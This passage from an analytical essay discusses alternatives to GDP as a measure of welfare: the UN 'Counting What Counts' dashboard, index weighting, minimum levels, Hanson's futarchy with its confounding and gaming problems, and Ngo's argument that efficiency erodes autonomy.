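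GDP and broader measures of welfare can diverge over time even without a deliberate policy. *Counting What Counts* points out that healthy life expectancy in Northern America stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic, while GDP per person kept growing. Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, it warns that AI could raise GDP while putting many people out of work.

### The United Nations dashboard

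In the 2024 Pact for the Future, UN member states asked the Secretary-General to convene experts who would recommend a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. They wanted the indicators to be usable in every country, with each country in charge of its own. The Secretary-General appointed 14 experts in May 2025, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as co-chairs. On 7 May 2026, the group released *Counting What Counts*, which proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. The United Nations calls the report the first global blueprint of its kind (*Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators*, 2026).

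| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | deaths in conflict, violence by partners, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, fine particles in city air |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | the richest 1%'s share of wealth, women's hourly earnings relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | natural assets, trust in other people, young people without work or training |

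The experts preferred indicators that are relevant to policy, easy to understand and based on internationally agreed methods. They also wanted statistical offices to publish them regularly for most of the world's population. Close to half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015. The experts left out things that produce welfare without being part of it, such as research and technology.

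These criteria make the dashboard practical, but several concern how easy something is to measure rather than how much people care about it. The American survey respondents who valued their children's health far above almost everything else would find it measured mainly by the share of babies born underweight and as part of figures for the whole population. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP acknowledges that the dashboard does not fully capture mental health.

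Some indicators are also hard to interpret because the same change can reflect either a burden or a benefit. The dashboard includes the share of time people spend on unpaid housework and care. A rise might mean that women have had to leave their jobs to look after relatives, or that parents now have the evenings they wanted with their children.

Member states welcomed the report but have not adopted its dashboard. Spain and Guyana began leading the negotiations in May 2026, and Malaysia later replaced Guyana. A call for contributions drew more than 160 submissions, and a paper based on them went to governments in September. On 10 November the negotiators released a plan for further consultations, followed by talks on a General Assembly resolution (United Nations, 2026).

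Some countries have started without waiting for a resolution. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own institutions, and Britain tracks 59 well-being indicators. IISD reports that Indonesia, Trinidad and Tobago, Ethiopia, Ghana and Zambia are helping to assess whether their existing data can support such measures. Countries will also have to decide what to do when the indicators conflict, which will be harder than collecting the data.

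### One index or a dashboard

Some of the governments want no headline number, others want a few, and others want a single index. The expert group also failed to agree on an index and recommended more work on a small number of indices.

Supporters of an index think nothing else could compete with GDP for attention. United Nations University argues that broad, fragmented sets of indicators tend to become secondary priorities and fail to steer decisions. Some of the people the expert group consulted also worried that too much complexity would leave GDP as the default. This seems plausible, since a minister who has to summarise 31 indicators in an interview will probably mention GDP growth instead.

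One index that the expert group considered would adjust average household income for inequality. A simple version uses the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has everything. Suppose income is left unchanged at a reference Gini index of 0.40. A country with an average income of $50,000 and a Gini index of 0.46 would then score $50,000 × 0.54/0.60 = $45,000, while one with $45,000 and a Gini index of 0.34 would score $45,000 × 0.66/0.60 = $49,500. The second country now ranks higher, which is right if people dislike inequality as much as the formula implies. But a reader who saw only the scores could not tell that someone had chosen how much inequality should matter.

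Every index contains choices of this kind. The Human Development Index, which the UN has published since 1990, puts health, education and income on a common scale and weights them equally. The expert group calls such weights transparent but essentially arbitrary. Weights can also be derived statistically from patterns in the data, but what matters can't be inferred from those patterns, so the weights still involve value judgments, which are harder to see. Experts can instead set the weights by discussion, or researchers can estimate them from people's choices, as Benjamin and colleagues did.

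Whether Europe or America comes out ahead can depend on the weights. In a hypothetical example, the EU scores 60 for current wellbeing and 40 for resources for the future, while the United States scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, the United States leads by 55 to 50. The EU leads only if current wellbeing gets more than two-thirds of the weight. Two people could accept every statistic and still disagree about which economy was doing better, because one cared more about the future.

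A dashboard of separate indicators would show people what they disagree about without settling who is right. Supporters regard this as a strength, since elected politicians can then argue about priorities in public. But a dashboard also makes failure easy to hide. If each of 31 indicators were equally likely to improve or worsen, a government could expect to have 15 or 16 improvements to advertise even in a year when welfare had not improved overall. A single index leaves less room for this, although officials who know its formula can target whichever component is easiest to raise, another example of Goodhart's law.

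A dashboard involves weighting too, since someone decides, for example, to give education two indicators and life satisfaction one. It can also miss how problems combine in individual lives. Two towns could each have half their residents lacking clean water and half lacking schooling, but in one town the same people lack both, while in the other everyone lacks exactly one. Separate figures for water and schooling would be identical for the two towns.

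Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025), in *Beyond GDP*, argue for measures that count the deprivations each person faces. Suppose a measure covers two things, and half the people in one town lack both, while everyone in a second town lacks exactly one. If a person must lack both to count as poor, half the first town is poor and nobody in the second is. If lacking one is enough, everyone in the second town is poor. The expert group included a multidimensional poverty index for this reason. The index's results still depend on how many deprivations a person must have to count as poor, but a household survey can at least show which people that cutoff leaves out.

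### Levels that nothing can offset

A council could avoid some arguments about weights by setting minimum levels first. It might decide, for example, that no project may cost a resident more than 5% of her income unless she receives compensation. Repainting the bus lane would then fail because Carol loses a fifth of her income, however much convenience Amira gains. If the council compensated Carol, it could return to comparing totals.

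*Counting What Counts* takes a similar position on the environment. It warns of a "sustainability mirage", in which growth in machinery, buildings and skills hides the loss of nature. A country that felled its forests and built factories worth more than the timber would look richer if its wealth were simply added up. The experts therefore want separate indicators of planetary boundaries, the limits within which scientists think humanity can live safely. They also say that torture and forced disappearances cannot meaningfully be reduced to metrics, and that countries need legal and institutional safeguards against them.

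The expert group did not build this idea into its measures. Its list includes greenhouse gas emissions and a biodiversity index, but sets no limit for either. The broader of its two possible headline indices would start from income and reduce it when health or another dimension fell below a benchmark such as the median. Suppose poor health reduces a country's score by 20%. If income rose from $30,000 to $50,000 and health stayed as bad, the score would rise from $24,000 to $40,000. Because growth can outweigh the penalty, the benchmark is not a minimum level in the strict sense.

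Strict minimums also cause problems. Under the council's rule, a resident who loses 4.9% of her income has no protection, while a loss of 5.1% can block a project that would help thousands. Any absolute limit on risk to life would rule out most roads. A poor country may already be below its minimums for both clean water and schooling but have money to fix only one, so it still has to weigh them against each other.

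Even so, minimum levels may be easier to endorse on reflection than a full set of weights. People who could never agree on how many points of income equal a point of health might agree that everyone should have safe water before a government counts anything else. Oregon's commissioners made a similar choice when they ranked life-saving treatments that lead to full recovery above dental caps.

### Whether consultation amounts to endorsement

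The UN expert group ran an online survey in November 2025, and more than 200 representatives of charities, universities, companies and other organisations joined a virtual consultation meeting in July 2026. Many of these representatives had probably thought about measurement for years, unlike most survey respondents.

The UN's consultations were useful for finding practical problems, such as missing data, and for drawing out objections. But participants spoke mainly for organisations that had chosen to take part, and, unlike in *America in One Room*, nobody recorded whether better information changed their minds. Many participants cautioned against politically sensitive or methodologically contested indicators. Leaving these out may help a proposal get through the General Assembly, but it could also remove some of the things people care about most.

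Public support for the general aim appears strong. Brosio and Giovannini report that 81% of respondents in six EU countries want indicators beyond GDP to guide national policy. But respondents can agree with this without saying what they would give up to improve any of those indicators. Someone who wants less pollution and someone who wants shorter hospital queues can both agree, yet disagree about which should get more of the budget.

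Otto Saki of the Ford Foundation warned at a UN event in July that governments should not treat the work as only a technocratic exercise, because the measures should reflect what societies value. To help find out what that is, organisers could show a random sample of citizens the same indicators for two countries, ask which had made more progress, and then reveal the weights their answers implied. If people stood by their answers after discussing them, and again a year later, the weights would have a better claim to reflective endorsement than any now in use. The expert group instead recommends that governments involve civil society organisations in adapting the dashboard and that town hall meetings follow each year's results.

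## Futarchy, and the argument that efficiency erodes autonomy

Under futarchy, a proposal would become law whenever betting market prices clearly implied that it would raise the government's measure of welfare. The government could therefore not ignore that measure, as it can ignore indicators it merely publishes. Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2023 that democracy combines a system for aggregating values with a system for aggregating information. He thought only the second works badly, so he wanted to replace only that one.

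Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, noted that only 29% of American adults could name their member of Congress. People who bet have more reason to learn, since they lose money when they are wrong. Orange juice futures have improved on official weather forecasts for Florida, and election betting markets beat major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. The outcomes of these forecasts were soon known, but a law's effects can take decades to appear. Hanson answers in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that every way of choosing policy relies on some guess about the long run. That is true, but it doesn't show that markets still forecast better than the alternatives over decades.

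### How a proposal becomes law

Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which Hanson calls GDP+, and independent agencies would calculate it each year. The simplest version is a discounted average of the square root of GDP in future years. GDP would have to rise from 100 to 121 to lift a year's score from 10 to 11, and to 144 to lift it to 12. A more elaborate version takes the square root separately for groups defined by region, age or income. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness. They would also have to decide whose welfare counts. Hanson suggests, as one possibility, a weight of 10% for any person anywhere and 50% for allies, possible children and likely immigrants.

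Suppose a country limits the working week to 40 hours, and somebody proposes abolishing the limit. The country measures welfare with a score from 0 to 1 that covers income and health, and traders can buy a contract that pays £100 times the score. The contract trades in two markets. The exchange cancels all trades in the first if the limit is kept, and all trades in the second if it is abolished.

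If the limit is abolished, a trader who paid £62 in the first market receives £65 if welfare turns out to be 0.65, or £58 if it is 0.58. If the limit stays, she gets her £62 back, so she has to think only about what would happen without the limit.

The same price can come from two simpler contracts. If traders see a 50% chance that the limit will go, a contract that pays £100 in that case is worth £50. If they expect a welfare score of 0.62 without the limit, a contract that pays £100 times the score in that case, and otherwise nothing, is worth £31. Then

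expected welfare if the limit goes = £31 / £50 = 0.62

The chance of adoption cancels out, so an unlikely proposal can still have a high price. (The calculation ignores any extra payment that traders demand for taking risks.)

| Measure of welfare | Price if the limit goes | Price if the limit stays |
|---|---|---|
| As defined today: income and health | £62 | £60 |
| As traders expect it to be defined in a year: income, health and free time | £57 | £59 |

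A proposal passes if traders price today's measure clearly higher with it than without it. In Hanson's example of a cautious rule, the gap between those prices must be at least twice the spread between buying and selling prices, in each of two consecutive weeks. If traders will buy at £61.80 and sell at £62.20, the spread is 40p, so a £2 gap is well above the 80p required. The proposer might pay a fee of $100,000 and get back ten times as much if the proposal passes.

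The second row shows a veto by traders who bet on welfare as representatives will define it a year later. They expect that definition to include free time. Welfare by that definition is lower without the limit, so the proposal fails. Because the veto relies on a forecast of how representatives will revise their definition, it gives futarchy some protection against a measure they would soon regret.

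A bus lane is too small to noticeably change a national score. Hanson would let markets approve a general rule for such projects, which might rely on a regional measure or a cost-benefit calculation. With a cost-benefit calculation, the town would again be adding up what Amira and Carol would pay. Gelman (2005), in *Questions about Futarchy*, asked what would happen if two conflicting proposals both promised an improvement. Under the basic rule, the first to qualify would become law and the second would then have to improve on it, so the outcome could depend on which qualified first.

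### Separating values from beliefs

Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily, and said he would bet against futarchy. He also told a newspaper that he would not use prediction markets to run an entire government, despite their strong record. Hanson replied in *Cowen Disses Futarchy* that elections, courts and constitutions are also far simpler than the problems they must solve. One commenter answered that no country relies on elected representatives for everything either, since governments also use judges, experts and referendums.

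Separating values from factual beliefs is a more serious difficulty than complexity. Suppose representatives add home ownership to the welfare measure because they believe owning a home makes families secure. If they are wrong, traders who know better can still profit by backing policies that raise ownership, because the bets pay out on the measure. The representatives' mistaken belief has become an official value, and traders have no incentive to correct it. The representatives could have listed security instead, but only if they had known which of their aims rested on a factual assumption.

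People also discover what they value by seeing where a principle leads, as Oregon's commissioners did. Hanson's plan leaves room for this through a legislative process close to reflective equilibrium. Representatives would start with GDP and hear proposals to amend it. Supporters of an amendment would point to real or hypothetical choices that the new measure gets right and the old one gets wrong, and opponents would look for the reverse.

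A variation that Hanson credits to Peter McCluskey comes closer still. Representatives would draw up a range of test choices between national outcomes, and juries or the legislature would later decide a random sample of them. The official measure would be whichever formula speculators expected to disagree least with those decisions. If the juries had good information and enough time, this would directly test the metric against something like considered judgments.

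The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz would do without the formula. *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, by Hanson, quotes his description of "predictocracy", in which decisions rest on market predictions of whether people will later approve of them. Traders might bet on whether a panel in ten years will be glad that the limit on working hours was removed. Hanson also quotes Abramowicz on the choice between two kinds of error. Legislators may define GDP+ badly, or later evaluators may judge badly, and it isn't clear in advance which is worse.

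Predictocracy aims more directly at endorsement than futarchy does, but a policy may change the people who later approve of it. After ten years of long working hours, the panel might have forgotten what they used to do with their evenings. Similarly, villagers who moved to make way for a dam might later approve of it because the move changed them.

### When a conditional price misleads

Even a perfect measure of welfare would be a poor guide if traders' prices did not reflect what a policy causes. Suppose an emergency spending package always adds 2 points to welfare. Good and bad years are equally likely, and without the package welfare is 100 in a good year and 80 in a bad one. Officials have private forecasts and adopt the package in 90% of bad years and 10% of good ones.

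| | Chance that the year is bad | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Officials adopt the package | 90% | 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 102 = 84 |
| Officials do not adopt it | 10% | 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 100 = 98 |

Accurate traders will price welfare 14 points lower with the package, although it helps every time, because its adoption is a sign of a bad year. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) raised this objection to futarchy in general form. Hanson had already recognised the problem for markets that only advise. His remedy is to let informed officials trade, or to let prices determine the decision directly, within a short, fixed period. In the example, the price gap would then no longer reflect what officials privately knew.

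The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that putting markets in charge does not solve the problem. Suppose traders bet on each of two coins landing heads, and the organiser flips whichever has the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A trader should prefer A to be flipped, yet she may pay more for B, because she will win if somebody else discovers that it always lands heads, and if they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and her bet will be cancelled and refunded.

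The damage depends on who learns the truth about B, and when. If other traders are sure to learn it before the market closes, B's price will end near $1 or near zero and the organiser will flip the right coin. But suppose there is only an even chance that anyone learns it, and the trader can't change her bid. She then breaks even on B at about 74 cents, so B's price could exceed A's even if A landed heads 70% of the time. If nobody learns the truth, the organiser would then flip a coin with a 59% chance of heads instead of 70%. A trader who can sell just before the close has less reason to overpay. One commenter also argued that the distortion mainly affects options that are unlikely to win.

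Hanson denies that futarchy needs causal estimates. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, he says that under standard decision theory people should pick the option with the highest expected utility, and that the markets produce those expectations. A reply to Dynomight, apparently also by Hanson, adds that prices will converge on whichever estimate is most profitable. In the spending example, however, the most profitable estimates are 84 and 98, and anyone who followed them would reject a package that works. Hanson's case therefore depends on giving markets control and timing the decision well. Dynomight's coins make that harder but not hopeless.

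Another remedy is to decide a small random share of questions by lottery and honour only the bets on those. A policy's adoption would then be no evidence of what officials know or what other traders think. But if the lottery decided one question in 1,000, traders' research would usually earn them nothing, so somebody would have to offer them far larger prizes.

### What the measure leaves out

A metric with the force of law could do more harm through its omissions than one that officials only consult. Hanson accepts that speculators would back policies that raise the score through measurement error as well as those that raise real welfare. He adds that anyone who learns from crude statistics runs the same risk, and that representatives can include things that are hard to measure. For example, the score could include the median of several independent commissions' rankings of the beauty and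 comfort of city centres around the world.

Hanson also distinguishes speculators from the teacher who neglects whatever her school does not test. He attributes her neglect to hidden effort and risk aversion, and he considers speculators largely free of both. This is a fair reply to concerns about noisy measures, but it doesn't address outcomes that aren't measured at all. Holmström and Milgrom's teacher may neglect curiosity even if the school measures test scores perfectly. The ministries and firms that carry out a law also do put in hidden effort, whoever approved it.

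Hanson answers the complaint that futarchy builds Goodhart's law into government by arguing that every system has some measure that decides who wins, and that politicians already game the count of votes. One advantage of votes over a formula is that a voter who has lost her free evenings can punish the government for it even if nobody ever listed free evenings as a goal. Under futarchy she would have to persuade representatives to amend the measure, or persuade traders that representatives soon will.

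Hanson allows for two ways to protect rights under futarchy. The welfare measure could give violations a large negative weight, or courts could strike down policies that break a constitution. Only the constitution sets a limit that growth can't outweigh.

Gelman thought formal decision rules suit institutions whose members agree on goals and must justify their choices carefully. Central banking fits that description better than most of politics does, and Hanson uses it as a test case because specialists agree fairly well on what good growth, inflation and unemployment figures look like. Across a whole government, much of the disagreement is about goals. Gelman observed that futarchy would replace the bargaining and persuasion politicians now use to settle such disagreements. The bargaining would probably move to the definition of welfare, where a small change in one weight could decide hundreds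 of later policies.

### Trials in blockchain organisations

The organisations that come closest to practising futarchy are those whose members hold digital tokens recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The token's price gives them an obvious measure of success. In late 2023 MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, began deciding proposals by comparing what traders would pay for the token if a proposal passes with what they would pay if it fails. In 2025 Optimism, another blockchain project, had forecasters use play money to choose the recipients of some of its grants.

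*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to raise the token's price if a proposal passes above its price if the proposal fails, without creating matching value. In a hypothetical case, a lead developer proposes to double her own pay and makes it known that she will quit if the proposal fails. The token is worth £10 today. Traders expect it to be worth £9.50 if she gets the money and £7 if she leaves, so the proposal passes and every holder is worse off than before she made it. The prices are accurate, but they compare the raise with her departure instead of with the status quo. The article concludes that such systems still need human reviewers.

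kas.eth and Hanson (2024), in *Designing Conditional Markets and Futarchy*, listed the alignment of founders with investors and meaningful participation among the open design questions. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* notes that the method has gained little traction as a practical tool. A better record would also say little about a nation. Token holders mostly want the same thing, a higher price, and those who disagree can sell. Carol can't sell her citizenship, and she and Amira do not want the same thing.

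### Sacrifice for a sacred goal

Hanson has since proposed a use for futarchy that relies less on what voters already want. He fears that the world's increasingly shared culture is drifting towards norms that will not sustain it, so small, insular groups with high birth rates may eventually replace most of it. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, he suggests that a large polity give perhaps 30% of the weight in its welfare measure to a distant goal that could not be reached if civilisation collapsed. His examples are the date when a million people live in space and the achievement of immortality. Peace, income, respect and leisure would make up the rest.

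He wants the goal to be sacred because people give up on ordinary goals that demand large sacrifices, but "might instead proudly suffer" for a sacred one. The weight given to this goal can decide whether a policy becomes law. Suppose a policy lowers the score for ordinary welfare by 2 points and raises the score for settling space by 5. With a 30% weight on space, the total changes by 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 5 = +0.1, and the policy becomes law. With a 20% weight, the total falls by 0.6.

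Traders would need opinions about events that may be centuries away. Hanson argues in *Reply to Moldbug* that small differences can be meaningful even when outcomes are very uncertain. In his example, people can't predict when they will die, but they can reasonably expect exercise to delay it. To avoid bets that nobody alive could collect, he would define welfare each year partly by the value of the official measure one year or twenty years later. Later voters could then reduce the weight on space, and traders who expected this would already value the goal less. The scheme would therefore work best if citizens kept endorsing it.

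Pride in suffering for a cause is weak evidence that people would endorse it on reflection, because treating a goal as sacred discourages them from asking what they give up for it. Citizens would also need to know that Hanson chose space partly as a means of preventing civilisational collapse. Someone who cares about her civilisation's survival could still adopt the goal knowing this, much as people put an alarm clock across the room to make themselves get up. Others might want to prevent a collapse but reject space settlement as the means, since a million people could live in space while life on Earth got worse. The markets would reward finding the cheapest way to settle space, which might not be the cheapest way to prevent a collapse.

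Hanson concedes that even the best experts have little idea how policy could change a culture, and he wants firms to practise changing their own first. He says that large firms last less than 20 years on the S&P 500 share index, mostly because their cultures go bad, and that two-thirds of their attempts to change culture fail. One commenter suggested that many firms reach the index partly by luck and drop out when their luck ends. If so, corporate decline is weaker evidence about culture than Hanson supposes. A deliberative poll could test the more important question of whether citizens would endorse the goal on reflection, if it told them the goal's purpose and what it might cost them each year.

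### The argument from autonomy

In March 2026 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that people who reason with economic concepts tend to overlook how efficiency erodes autonomy. Ngo uses "autonomy" to mean, roughly, being able to survive and pursue one's plans without relying on others, even when other people are hostile. Individuals, families, communities and nations can all have it. The short-term gains from efficiency are easy to count, while the benefits of autonomy appear slowly, or only in a crisis. Ngo gives three reasons why economists overlook these benefits.

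Economic models do not easily connect the interests of individuals with those of the groups they form. For example, national identity and social trust help predict a country's prosperity, but it is hard to say what either is worth to any one resident.

Another concerns threats and commitments. A state may spend more on punishing a thief than he stole, and Britain spent more on recovering the Falkland Islands than a cost-benefit analysis would have justified. Each decision looks wasteful by itself, but a reputation for acting this way deters others. Threats can also work without anyone carrying them out. A tyrant who executes a few people for disloyalty can lead thousands of others to inform on their neighbours, and a count of executions would leave out most of his power.

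Finally, Ngo argues that some things are valuable only while they are not for sale, whereas economists assume that everything has a price. Nobody can trust a leader whose integrity has a price, however high, and a country that gives up one province has a harder time convincing anyone it will defend the next.

Economists already know much of this, as commenters pointed out. Game theory courses use repeated games to explain deterrence, and the 2024 Nobel prize in economics went to research on how political institutions affect prosperity. Ngo's complaint still applies to practice, because a council that adds up willingness to pay doesn't use any of that theory. Ngo also criticizes proposals to pay AI systems to cooperate and the habit of tracking AI progress through GDP growth.

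### Betting, land and trade

Ngo thinks prediction markets weaken institutions by letting insiders turn influence into money. Suppose a lobby wants a minister to announce a policy. It opens a market on which of the next ten days the minister will announce it, and all bets are cancelled if there is no announcement. For each day, the lobby sells contracts at 10p that pay £1 if the announcement comes that day. The minister anonymously buys 100,000 contracts for Tuesday at a cost of £10,000, makes the announcement on Tuesday and collects £100,000, without any agreement that a prosecutor could find.

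A commenter was more worried about sabotage, since a large project is easier to spoil than to improve, and a member of the project could bet on its failure. Hanson thinks this is rare. The closest case he found was a PaineWebber employee who damaged his firm's computers in 2002 after betting that its shares would fall. The shares did not fall, and he was soon caught. An economist would call both schemes external costs and look for rules against them. For example, Hanson's plan for company markets would require chief executives to trade under their own names. Ngo's bribe works best where officials decide and markets only predict, so futarchy proper would offer fewer chances for it, though it would still depend on the people who measure welfare and interpret laws.

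Land value taxes are a harder case for economists, who strongly favour them. Nobody can produce more land, so taxing its value discourages useful activity less than taxing work does. But suppose ten people run a community centre that earns £5,000 a year on a valuable plot. A 20% income tax would take £1,000. A land value tax might take £20,000, the same as it would from a shop on that plot, and the group would have to earn far more or leave.

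One commenter replied that the group already bears this cost, because it gives up the rent it could charge for the plot. Ngo answers persuasively that offering someone $1,000 to quit her job and taking $1,000 from her are the same in terms of opportunity cost, but only the second harms her. A better reply for the economists is that followers of Henry George, the nineteenth-century writer who made the tax famous, would return much of the revenue as an equal payment to everyone. If each of the ten members received £2,000, together they could pay the whole tax. The tax might also open up land to people who can't now afford any, and defending existing owners does nothing for those people's autonomy, which also counts.

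On trade, Ngo argues that the United States gained cheap goods by moving production abroad, and now relies on China for parts of its military supply chain. The standard reply is that autonomy can be valued like insurance. Suppose imported components save a country £1 billion a year, and losing them suddenly would cost £60 billion. If the annual chance of losing them is 1%, the expected loss is £600 million a year, so the country should import. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is £1.2 billion, so it should keep its own factories. A commenter added that paying factories directly to stay open would be more efficient than tariffs. Ngo raises the argument that mutual dependence makes war less likely, but answers that the United States depends more on Chinese industry than China does on American industry. He also looked up what economists had written about American tariffs, found that some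 had discussed China's power, and called the results ambiguous.

Treating the loss as insurance assumes that the policy doesn't affect the risk. A fire is no more likely to start because a house would burn well, but a rival has more reason to threaten a country that can't manage without it. The rival can also benefit from the threat without interrupting supply. In a standard bargaining model, two sides divide the gains from a deal so that each gains the same amount compared with having no deal.

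| | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, while A has its own factories | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Deal, while A has its own factories | £5 billion | £5 billion | £10 billion |
| No deal, after A's factories have closed | −£4 billion | £0 | −£4 billion |
| Deal, after A's factories have closed | £3 billion | £7 billion | £10 billion |

The closures cost country A £2 billion a year, although trade never stops and the combined gain stays at £10 billion. The loss might be a concession on fishing rights or a vote at the United Nations, and an analyst who waited for a disruption would never record it. An economist who had thought of the threat could add it to the calculation, but would have to forecast what a hostile government will demand, which is much harder than forecasting fires.

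### What would remain unpriced

Insurance and external costs account for much of what Ngo describes. Individuals' wish for control over their lives is also partly measurable, since freedom of choice was one of the heavily weighted aspects in Benjamin and colleagues' surveys. But those weights don't show what people would give up to help their town or church resist outsiders.

Some kinds of autonomy are lost when they are subsidized. Ngo thinks that churches, universities and groups such as the Amish try out ways of living that others learn from. Economists usually recommend subsidizing external benefits like this, but a community that lives on a grant has to please whoever awards it. Ngo makes the same point about tax exemptions for charities. An unconditional payment to every resident, like the one George's followers want, avoids much of the problem because no official decides who deserves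 it.

Another gap concerns the conditions that make prices meaningful. As one commenter put it, a market can't work until courts, secure borders and honest leaders are in place, so they can't safely be treated as goods within it. An analyst can estimate what honest courts add to national income, but she can't use that figure to decide how large a bribe a judge should accept, because people couldn't plan around the rulings of a court that took bribes, even efficient ones.

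This does not show that everyone would put autonomy first on reflection. A close-knit community can keep its independence from outsiders by making it very hard for members to leave, and a landowner's freedom from taxes can leave a tenant more dependent on him. Ngo presents the argument as a set of neglected considerations and gives no rule for weighing them, so people would still have to decide how much efficiency to give up and for whose autonomy.

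The bus lane example shows how easily a calculation can omit a loss of autonomy. If the council repaints the lane and pays Carol £2,000 a year, the change counts as a Pareto improvement. But Carol, who used to be able to get to work by herself, now relies on a payment that the next council can cancel. The £2,000 compensates her for that dependence only if she thought of it when she was asked her price.
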